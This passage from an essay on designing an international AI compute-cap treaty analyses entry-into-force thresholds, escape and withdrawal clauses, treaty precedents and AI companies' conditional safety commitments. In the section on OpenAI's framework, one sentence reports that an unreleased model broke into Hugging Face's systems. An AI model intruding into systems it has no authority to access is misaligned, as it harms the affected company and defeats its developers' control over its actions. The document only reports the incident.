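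The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war reversed the rule. Under Article 82, the convention stayed in force among the belligerents that had joined, even if another had not. This made a large difference in the Second World War, because the Soviet Union had not joined. The old rule would have ended Germany's and Britain's treaty duties towards each other's prisoners when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Instead, both remained bound, and most British prisoners in German camps survived. Germany used the Soviet absence from the convention as an excuse for its treatment of Soviet prisoners, of whom about three million died. Nazi ideology explains those deaths better than that absence does, but the new rule gave the prisoners of a non-member no protection.

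At Nuremberg in 1946, defendants argued that the 1907 convention had not applied because some belligerents had not joined it. The judges said they did not need to decide this, because by 1939 the rules had become custom that bound everyone.

An AI agreement could not simply copy the solution in the 1929 prisoner-of-war convention. An army can follow the rules for one enemy's prisoners and ignore them for another's, but a model trained to match a non-member also threatens the other members. The cap therefore has to stay or be lifted for everyone. Members could still keep their other duties to one another, such as admitting inspectors and reporting thefts, so that they could at least watch what the others did after the cap was lifted.

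### What AI companies promise about their rivals

Some AI companies have already written clauses of this kind. Their safety policies set out what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and provide for the possibility that rivals will take fewer. Finke encourages companies to develop their conditions for releasing models into ones that an international agreement could use.

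OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area, such as biology or cyberattacks, if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

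OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger the world already faces, which limits how much OpenAI can reduce it by being careful. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, but it sets no fixed minimum. If the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very weak ones, and only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it. OpenAI also decides whether the rival has crossed the line, and it would profit from deciding that the rival has.

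The clause drew criticism within a day, according to Fortune (2025). One reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the document's structure more sensible than before but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that they work. That omission makes it harder to check whether OpenAI is more protective than a rival. A less conspicuous passage in the framework could lead to the same result, because it has OpenAI's internal safety group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage does not include the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival.

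OpenAI has not publicly acknowledged using the clause, and in 2026 it slowed some of its training instead. After one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after the first Astra results, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. New monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in September it still used the existing Critical threshold to classify Astra.

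OpenAI evidently accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It later said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared standards so that a cautious developer would not fall behind. But a pause of a few weeks by one of the leading companies is weak evidence of what it would do once a rival had overtaken it.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser than OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, describes some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless all the relevant developers take them. It says the company's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The reasoning is similar to OpenAI's, but the clause includes no test for what others must have done, no duty to announce a change and no minimum level of safeguards. Google DeepMind has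 not publicly invoked the clause, though the wording is open enough that it could probably act on it without saying so.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to have a clause much like OpenAI's. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policies committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Those policies also said Anthropic might lower the requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic replaced these terms in February 2026. The current policy, version 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

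This reverses the escape clause. The old policy applied the strict rule until a rival's conduct lifted it, whereas the new one applies the rule only once rivals' conduct triggers it, so the trigger works more like an entry-into-force condition. The burden of proof also shifts, because uncertainty about what rivals were doing used to leave the strict rule in place and now leaves it switched off.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. An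 obvious objection is that the old clause already covered that case, so Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

On the other hand, a promise that the company no longer expected to keep would have misled people who relied on it, and the new policy at least states its conditions plainly. Anthropic has also shown restraint since then without a matching commitment from everyone else. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which would also bind competitors.

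Anthropic never had to prove that a rival had crossed a threshold, because it could rewrite its policy whenever it wanted. California now requires large AI developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days and give their reasons, but developers do not need anyone's permission to make those changes. A treaty member would ordinarily need the other members' agreement to change the treaty's terms, so the wording of an escape clause matters much more in a treaty than in a company's policy.

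## Should an AI agreement bind anyone before the key states have joined?

An entry-into-force condition protects a government that ratifies early, much as Anthropic's conditional commitments protect the company. The government can commit without knowing who else will, because the treaty won't bind it if the others refuse. But the treaty restrains nobody until the condition is met, which can take decades if negotiators set the condition badly.

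### Counting states and naming them

The table compares three treaties that name the states they need with two that do not.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time to take effect | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three named states | About two months | Any of the three |
| NPT (1968) | Three named states and 40 others | 20 months | Any of the three |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, with 55% of listed emissions | Just over seven years | Nobody alone at first, later Russia |
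| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Any of the 44 |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Five signatories, at least three of them Council members | Not in force after two years | Nobody alone |

The NPT could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it. The two superpowers deposited their ratifications on the same day, 5 March 1970, and the treaty took effect at once, so neither was bound before the other. France and China, the other nuclear-armed states, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had required their ratification too, it would have taken effect 22 years later.

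The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so neither could block the protocol alone. After President Bush rejected it in 2001, the other industrialised states could not reach 55% without Russia, because together they accounted for less than 47%. This gave Russia a veto that nobody had intended, and Russia used it to win concessions. Other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, and in 2004 the European Union agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

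The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. The 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect are the members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India, which never signed, objected that this condition put pressure on a state that had not agreed to it.

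As of 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, but it is not one of the 44, so the treaty is no closer to taking effect.

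Some of the states that have not ratified also give each other reasons to wait. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification. Russia needed only a domestic law to do this because the treaty was not in force. Otherwise, it would have had to invoke a supreme-interests clause and give six months' notice.

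The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, set a much lower threshold for its AI convention, which contains general duties on human rights and democracy but no compute cap. Under Article 30, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026, and it does not count as a member state. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further ratification by 9 November. Ratification by three of the 15 member states that have signed, plus any one other signatory, would be enough to bring the convention into force. A low threshold lets willing governments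 start without the others, but in this case it has not led them to ratify quickly.

### Ten states and a minimum

A simple model helps explain why a condition of this kind can persuade states to join at all. Suppose that each of ten states would lose 10 units by restraining itself, and that its restraint would give every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that acts alone ends up 7 worse off, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 30 and lose 10, ending up 20 better off.

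Now suppose a treaty binds its members only once four have joined. If exactly four join, each gets 12 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of them drops out, the treaty fails and that state gets nothing, so none of the four gains by leaving. The six outsiders get 12 each and give up nothing. A fifth state would net only 5 by joining, so it stays out.

| Minimum | Each joiner nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Refusals needed to block |
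|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 7 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 140 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 | 1 |

A higher minimum makes the treaty more valuable but easier to block. It also changes a hesitant government's best choice. If all ten states must join, signing is the safe choice, because a state that signs gains 20 if the other nine sign and loses nothing if they don't. If four are enough, every state would prefer to be one of the six outsiders, and if seven hold out for that, too few remain to form the treaty.

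Governments rarely know how much a treaty is worth to the others. *Creating a Good Atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993), a paper on climate treaties, analysed minimum participation under this uncertainty. A high minimum gives each state more reason to sign, because its signature is more likely to decide the outcome, but it also raises the risk that too few states will sign. If each of the ten states has an independent 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, all ten will join only 60% of the time, while at least nine will join 91% of the time. A minimum of nine would therefore be much safer, except that it tempts each state to be the one that stays out.

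*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models states that set the minimum participation themselves, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In the model, the states agree on a binding minimum, and some vote for it without intending to sign. In the example above, an outsider gets 12 from a treaty among four and nothing if no treaty forms, so it has good reason to help the four get started.

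The scheme depends on members being willing to abandon the treaty if too few states join, and with a minimum of ten they might not be. If one state refuses, the other nine could still net 17 each by lowering the minimum and going ahead. A state that expects this will refuse and get 27 without joining. Four is the smallest group that gains by acting. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose 1 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop is believable.

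Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, used similar reasoning in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) to conclude that a treaty nobody wants to leave can attract many members only when they would gain little from cooperating. The same holds in the example. If each state's restraint were worth 6 instead of 3, two states would gain by acting on their own, and the other eight would have less reason to join even though joining would matter more.

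The protection also weakens once the treaty takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for it to take effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. One of the four members could then withdraw and collect 9 from the other three, who would each lose 1. To prevent this, the drafters would have to make the limits lapse when membership drops below the minimum.

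### A state that gains from racing

The ten states in this model are identical, and none of them benefits from getting ahead of the others. Suppose instead that one state gains an extra 25 if it races ahead while the other nine hold back, and that its lead leaves each of the nine worse off by 20. Each of the nine would then lose 3 by holding back without it, so they will not do so. If the treaty cannot take effect until that state, or all ten, have joined, the state cannot get its lead by staying out, because nobody else will hold back. It nets 20 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins.

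Requiring a particular state to join before the treaty takes effect works only if that state wants to exploit the others' restraint. A government that expects to win an open race, and values that victory at 25, will refuse a treaty worth 20 to it. Naming such a state in the treaty gives it a legal veto. The other nine could buy its agreement. A payment of 1 from each would raise its total to 29 and leave each of them with 19. The concessions Russia won over Kyoto were a payment of this kind. But a state that knows it can block the treaty has good reason to ask for more than it needs.

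Whether the agreement should name the racing state as a required member depends on how much its lead would harm the others. If the lead harmed each of them by 10 instead of 20, the nine would still net 7 each without the racing state, and waiting for it would be a mistake. The break-even point in this example is a harm of 17. Above that, refusing to start without the racing state is also more credible than refusing to start without an ordinary tenth state, because the nine would lose by going ahead.

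### What players do in the laboratory

Economists have tested minimum participation in experiments with paid volunteers, who were less willing to tolerate free riders than the models assume. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Each token contributed paid all four players 0.4 tokens each in one version and 0.65 in another. Before contributing, players could join an organisation that punished members who held tokens back, but it formed only if everyone who had joined then voted for it.

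At a return of 0.4 per token to each player, three members who contribute everything get 24 tokens each, before sharing the organisation's small running cost. That is better than keeping their 20. At 0.65, two members get 26 each. The theory therefore predicted organisations of three and two, with the remaining players free-riding. Players often formed organisations, and these raised contributions, but they were unwilling to set up such small ones. They preferred getting nothing extra to contributing while somebody else free-rode.

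*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (2011), by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, adds the possibility of cheating. Members could break their commitments and had to pay for an enforcer to prevent this. In theory, this should have produced larger coalitions and more contributions, since more members are needed to cover the cost. But contributions fell, partly because many members cheated. They rose significantly when the experimenters let a coalition form only if every player joined.

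Both experiments support a high minimum, for a reason missing from Barrett's argument. A threat to abandon the treaty may be believable even when carrying it out would hurt those who made it, because people will accept losses to avoid being exploited. Legislators can feel the same way. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries. However, the players had equal stakes and could lose only a few tokens, and none of them gained from racing. The results are better evidence of how a parliament might react to free riders than of whether a leading AI power would sign.

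### Whom an AI agreement should wait for

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the lowest threshold for entry into force of any compute-cap draft. It would take effect 60 days after any two states, such as Luxembourg and Tuvalu, had ratified it, and would bind each later member 30 days after that member ratified. A large AI power that joined before its main rival would therefore have to obey a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP while the rival remained free to exceed it. The member's only recourse would be the draft's withdrawal clause.

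The advantage of such a low bar is that the treaty would take effect. Its members would hold yearly conferences, set up a hotline and begin negotiating an inspection agency, and no government could prevent this by refusing to sign. Small states that could never afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would lose little by joining first. But the condition would give no assurance to the states whose restraint matters, so each would probably wait for the others, as it would without a treaty.

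Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose governing council would have the United States and China as its first members. They call both countries essential because most frontier development happens there, and argue that together the two could bring in nearly every other state through their influence, shared access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Finke likewise expects members to press outsiders to join, and assumes that some stay out mainly to test whether the agreement could survive without them.

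If they are right, the entry-into-force condition should name the United States and China and very few others. Under a cap, a lead by either would plainly be dangerous to the other, so both pass the test in the racing example. A state that is years behind probably does not, and naming it would give it the kind of veto that has held up the nuclear test ban. Such a state could still catch up later, but an entry-into-force condition is poorly suited to that risk because it applies only at the start.

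A Kyoto-style threshold based on shares of the world's computing power would work poorly at current shares, though it looks more neutral than a list of required states. Epoch AI estimates that the United States holds 72% and China 10%, so the United States would meet a 55% threshold by itself. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold would have to exceed 90%, and then other states holding about half of the remaining 18% could block the treaty too. Naming China as a required party would be simpler. The shares will also change, and a state could gain a veto by buying chips unless the drafters fixed a base year, as Kyoto's did.

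The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, is a useful precedent for letting some states go first. By default, it would take effect only when every state in the region had joined and the outside powers had accepted their part, but any state could waive those conditions for itself. By 1969 the treaty was in force among the states that had waived them. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and stayed unbound until 1994, and Cuba, the last state in the region to ratify, did so in 2002. An AI agreement could allow similar waivers, so that a state with few chips could accept inspections at once while the United States and China waited for each other.

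### Offers to slow down if others do

Some heads of AI companies have stated their own conditions. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a minimum short of universal participation. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that they could work something out. Scher and colleagues cite an interview in which Elon Musk indicated that he had joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. Musk is in the same position as the lone state in the model, which would bear the full burden of restraint without stopping anyone else.

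OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It left OpenAI to judge the rival's chances and values, and OpenAI has not yet stopped competing with any rival under the promise.

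A company risks nothing by offering to pause if everyone else does, as long as nobody expects the others to pause, so a company that doesn't want to stop can make the offer as easily as one that does. An offer is more informative when it names who else must act, defines what counts as slowing down and specifies what evidence would be enough. Companies would have trouble going that far by themselves, since competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, and none of them can speak for China. Still, these offers make it harder for a company to oppose a treaty that meets its own stated condition.

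Governments have done this more concretely with nuclear tests. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from the start of test-ban talks, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. The Soviets exploded two more bombs in early November, but Eisenhower kept to the suspension, and the Soviets then stopped testing too. In 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume unless a Western power did. France, which had no part in the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, it cited the French tests among its reasons, although the crisis over Berlin and its generals' wish to try larger bombs probably mattered more. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

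That exchange of promises kept the two main rivals from testing for almost three years without a treaty, and it ended with two days' public warning. The United States and China have not gone as far on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered to limit AI training. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

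### While the treaty waits

A delay would weaken a compute cap more than most other limits, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall about sixfold over the 20 months that the NPT took to enter into force. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when governments signed, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took. Over the seven years that Kyoto took, the computing needed would fall more than two-thousandfold if the trend lasted. Miotti expects to lower the cap over time, but the first conference to review it would meet a year after the treaty takes effect, so a delay would also postpone that correction. Companies would also have an incentive to finish their largest training runs before the treaty takes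 effect.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places limited duties on states before a treaty takes effect. A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, provided that the treaty's start is not unduly delayed. Rushing to train a model far above the agreed cap might violate this rule, since nobody can undo a training run. But a government could reply that the run was still lawful, and no inspectors would yet be in place to report it.

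Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally. To enter into force, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 needed acceptance by states with 85% of its members' trade, which it never got. Eight governments began applying most of the agreement in January 1948 under a protocol that let each leave on 60 days' notice. Dozens of others joined them, and the arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application would suit a compute cap if both main rivals adopted it together. A rival that did so alone would lose the protection that the entry-into-force condition was supposed to give it.

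Monitoring is easier to start early, because a state can open its data centres to inspection without falling behind. The nuclear test ban has worked this way since 1996, although the treaty has not yet taken effect. Every signatory belongs to its preparatory commission, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, and the commission runs a worldwide network of sensors that detected all six North Korean tests. The Korea Times reports fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty does not fully explain this decline, since the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before it existed. President Trump accused Russia and China in 2025 of testing secretly, which both deny, but inspectors have no right to check on site until the treaty takes effect.

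Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence for an AI agreement, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration, tracking their chips and researching ways to verify limits. They would then confidentially tell each other where their large data centres are, and give advance notice of training runs above an agreed size. Binding limits would come later, after the two had tested methods for checking how chips are used. Each government would therefore learn something about the other before it accepted binding limits, and could use the declared sites as a baseline for noticing new construction.

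None of this would stop a dangerous training run during the wait. The two governments could add a temporary cap that applied only while both observed it and expired on a fixed date. Finke considers a fixed time limit useful as a stopgap while states work out better conditions, but warns that developers who expect it to lapse will spend the time preparing to resume. A short term would make the cap easier to accept but would also make those preparations more worthwhile. A long term could reduce the pressure to ratify a permanent agreement, because governments that already get most of what they want from a temporary one may leave it in place, as the trading nations did for 47 years.

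## Do exit rights bring in more members and stronger promises?

A government that hesitates over a compute cap might sign if it could get out later, and might accept a stricter cap for the same reason. Political scientists have studied this argument mostly in treaties on trade, investment and the environment. They usually use "escape clause" to mean a right to suspend obligations temporarily, and treat withdrawal separately. The difference matters because the best-known model concerns temporary suspension, while arms-control treaties usually offer only withdrawal.

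### Why escaping should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low. Domestic firms press each government for protection from imports. The pressure varies unpredictably from year to year, and neither government can see how strong it is in the other country. In some years the pressure is so strong that a government will raise tariffs regardless of the treaty. Under a treaty without an escape clause, that is a breach, so the other government retaliates and cooperation ends. With an escape clause, the government can raise tariffs for a while and then return to the agreement, provided it openly accepts a penalty, such as lowering some other tariff.

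In a simplified version with invented numbers, each government's restraint is worth 10 a year to the other. A government usually loses 2 a year by restraining itself, but in a bad year, which comes one year in ten, it loses 40. Each government values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. If both always kept their promises, each would gain a net 4.2 in an average year, and all future years together would be worth 37.8 today. That is less than the 40 a government loses by complying in a bad year, so it breaks the treaty in its first bad year. The chance that neither government has a bad year in ten years is about 12%.

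Now suppose that a government may skip a year's restraint if it pays. The result depends on the price.

| Cost of escaping for a year | In an ordinary year | In a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Escape | Escape | The treaty achieves nothing |
| Between 2 and about 34 | Comply | Escape, then return | The treaty lasts |
| Above about 34 | Comply | Break the treaty for good | The treaty ends in the first bad year |

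If the payment is below 2, paying costs a government less than complying, even when nothing is wrong. A payment above 34 exceeds what the rest of the relationship is worth. Between these limits, a government will pay without being forced, because it wants the treaty to continue and knows that the other side would treat an unpaid escape as a breach. An international body only has to tell the members who has paid.

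Rosendorff and Milner add that such a clause should make a treaty easier to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms the longer they expect it to last. An escape clause lets a government adjust its position later if it accepts a penalty, so less depends on the first bargain.

The record of world trade gives good support to the model's claim that governments use escape clauses more often when the penalty for using them is smaller. The main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) required a government to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation, and governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Antidumping duties, which are taxes on imports sold at unfairly low prices, required no compensation, and governments used them more than 2,000 times after 1970. These figures do not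 show whether any country joined because of the escape clauses. On that question, Rosendorff and Milner rely on the judgement of trade scholars that many countries would not have signed without safeguards.

There is less support for the idea that the system depends on compensation or retaliation. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes research by Krzysztof Pelc showing that both faded until they played only a trivial role in GATT's escape clause. Governments instead had to show that their circumstances justified an exception, and others could challenge them, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. Requiring governments to justify an exception can apparently serve some of the same purpose as compensation or retaliation.

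### A shock that does not pass

In the model, the trouble starts inside a member state. The escape clauses proposed for AI respond to trouble outside, when a non-member advances, which would affect every member at once. Rosendorff and Milner considered a similar case, in which a new competitor in a third country could increase the pressure on both governments together, and argue that this would not change their main result. The numerical example supports this, since the highest workable cost is still about 34 if bad years always strike both governments at the same time.

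How long the pressure lasts matters much more. In the model, one year's pressure has no effect on the next year's, so a government that escapes can expect to return soon and has reason to keep that option. But a non-member that has caught up will probably not fall behind again. If each bad year has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the most a government would pay each year to keep the treaty alive drops from 34 to 3.8, because the good years are so far off. At 95%, it drops to 1.9, which is too low to stop governments from escaping in ordinary years, so no escape cost works. If the change is permanent, a government will pay nothing.

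An AI agreement therefore could not rely on a fee to discipline members that use the escape clause because a non-member has caught up. It would have to require evidence, as GATT came to do. Members might find this easier than trading partners do, because they can look for a non-member's new data centre themselves, while trading partners cannot observe how hard steel firms are lobbying another government. The evidence could still be wrong or fraudulent, as with any trigger.

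A penalty for using the escape clause could serve a different purpose. A member whose own AI companies want to resume training looks much more like the governments in the model, and it might use a non-member's modest advance as an excuse to let them. It would be less likely to try this under temporary pressure if it had to give something up, such as access to the other members' chips.

### Exit clauses are not handed out at random

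Most treaties offer some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a random sample of more than 200 treaties, and temporary escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 treaties, around 6%, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no limit on their duration. The terms of exit vary more than the right itself, and Huysmans and Crombez (2016) point out that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from the twelve months' notice that general treaty law would otherwise require.

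*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) looked for a pattern in these details across a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Exit clauses appeared in 60% of them. According to Helfer's summary, notice periods were longer where each state would be tempted to break its promises while the others kept theirs. A compute cap creates that temptation, so the pattern suggests a long notice period. Finke was more worried about a non-member than about cheating among members, and so proposed only four months.

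These studies explain why negotiators choose a clause, not what effect it has. That effect is hard to measure because the reasons for choosing a clause can also affect membership. Suppose that treaties on easy subjects attract 80 members each, while treaties on contentious subjects attract 40, or 50 if they include an exit right. If negotiators add exit rights to all the contentious treaties and no others, treaties with an exit right will average 50 members and treaties without one will average 80. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that exit rights reduce membership by 30, when in fact they increase it by ten.

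The error can also be in the opposite direction. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit terms of 2,536 investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in another. Some let a state leave at any time, while others bind it for decades. Democracies whose firms invest abroad want to stay free to change policy, but also to stop host governments from seizing assets. The study found that they accepted easy exit with democratic hosts and demanded longer commitments from autocratic ones. Autocratic investing countries showed no such pattern.

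That result held after the researchers accounted for the rest of each treaty's flexibility, changes over time, differences between countries, and which pairs of states sign treaties at all. It means strict exit terms, as well as generous ones, can be a sign that negotiators expected trouble. A raw comparison might then make a strict clause look like the cause of disputes that were likely from the start. Without knowing what the negotiators feared, a researcher cannot tell which way the comparison is biased.

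### Who joins

The largest direct test of whether withdrawal terms affect joining covers 619 environmental treaties. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used a statistical network model, which allows for states signing partly because others have. Compared with treaties that had the standard twelve-month notice period, a state's odds of signing between 2004 and 2014 were more than ten times as high if the period was longer and about a sixth as high if it was shorter.

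A long notice period makes leaving harder. If the result were reliable, it would suggest that states care more about being protected when others leave than about being able to leave easily themselves. That would be a reason against a short notice period in an AI agreement.

But the result held up poorly in the researchers' own checks. Only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods, so a few unusually popular ones could account for much of the effect. When the researchers studied ratification instead of signature, the odds were 2.8 times as high, rather than ten times. In the same analysis for 1994 to 2004, the effect reversed, and long notice cut the odds of signing to about a sixtieth. Short notice made no clear difference in that decade. Treaties that specified no notice period were more likely to be signed than those with twelve months' notice, whereas in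 the later period they were less likely to be.

The results for a broader measure of flexibility also reversed between the two decades. Peacock and colleagues scored each treaty from 0 to 3 on whether members could make reservations, claim exceptions or amend the text. Each additional point roughly halved the odds of signing in the earlier decade and doubled them in the later one. The researchers suggest that the effect of long notice has changed over time. It is at least as likely that these measures reflect other differences between the treaties of the two decades.

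The researchers addressed part of the selection problem by looking separately at states that joined after the treaty took effect, since a state that helped write a treaty may have shaped its exit clause and already intended to join. Among the later joiners, long notice still went with higher odds, about 3.9 times as high. But negotiators may still have put long notice periods into treaties they already expected to be popular.

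In both decades, however, states were more likely to sign a treaty if they had already signed others with the same notice period. In the later decade, the odds of signing were twice as high for states that had signed four such treaties as for states that had signed one. That gives AI negotiators a modest reason to use a notice period that governments already know, though states may also have signed these treaties because they resembled earlier ones in other ways.

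The trade evidence is better. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) compared states that might join a single treaty system, that of GATT and the World Trade Organization (WTO). These states all face the same treaty text, which avoids the problem that negotiators write different clauses for different subjects. The rules allow antidumping duties, but a government can impose them only if it has the necessary domestic law and officials.

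States with antidumping laws might still differ from the rest, and joining the WTO might lead a state to adopt such a law. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining did have this effect, and adjusted for it by modelling both decisions. After the correction, states that could use the escape were still significantly more likely to join. The correction depends on assumptions about why governments adopt these laws, and a government that had decided to open its economy might have prepared to adopt the law and join the WTO together. Even so, this is the strongest statistical evidence for the reassurance argument.

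### How much they promise

Kucik and Reinhardt also found that states with antidumping laws accepted lower tariff ceilings when they joined the WTO and then charged lower tariffs. A state that used its escape right to make its promises meaningless would have kept its ceilings and tariffs high.

*The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found the same association in 587 regional and bilateral trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. The study measured depth by counting how many of 48 provisions, on subjects such as services, investment and patents, each agreement contained. It also counted how many of four kinds of escape provision each agreement had. The chance of having all four was 63 percentage points higher for the deepest agreement than for the shallowest. Deep agreements also gave governments about eight more years to phase out their tariffs.

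The researchers did not test whether deeper agreements lead to escape provisions or the reverse, but they think that depth usually comes first, because governments announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they negotiate the escape provisions. Governments may promise more because they know they can escape, in which case they would promise less if the clause were removed. Or the firms that stand to lose from a deep agreement may demand escape provisions in return, in which case the government might have signed without them. AI companies facing a compute cap would presumably lobby in the same way.

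On either reading, negotiators who want a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP should expect more pressure for exit rights than those who would accept a higher one. They might be able to grant some of these rights without weakening the agreement much. Baccini and colleagues found that agreements with more escape provisions also placed more restrictions on their use, such as limiting them to the first years of the agreement. An agreement with all four escape provisions was 83 percentage points more likely to have at least one such restriction than an agreement with no escape provisions.

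### Who stays

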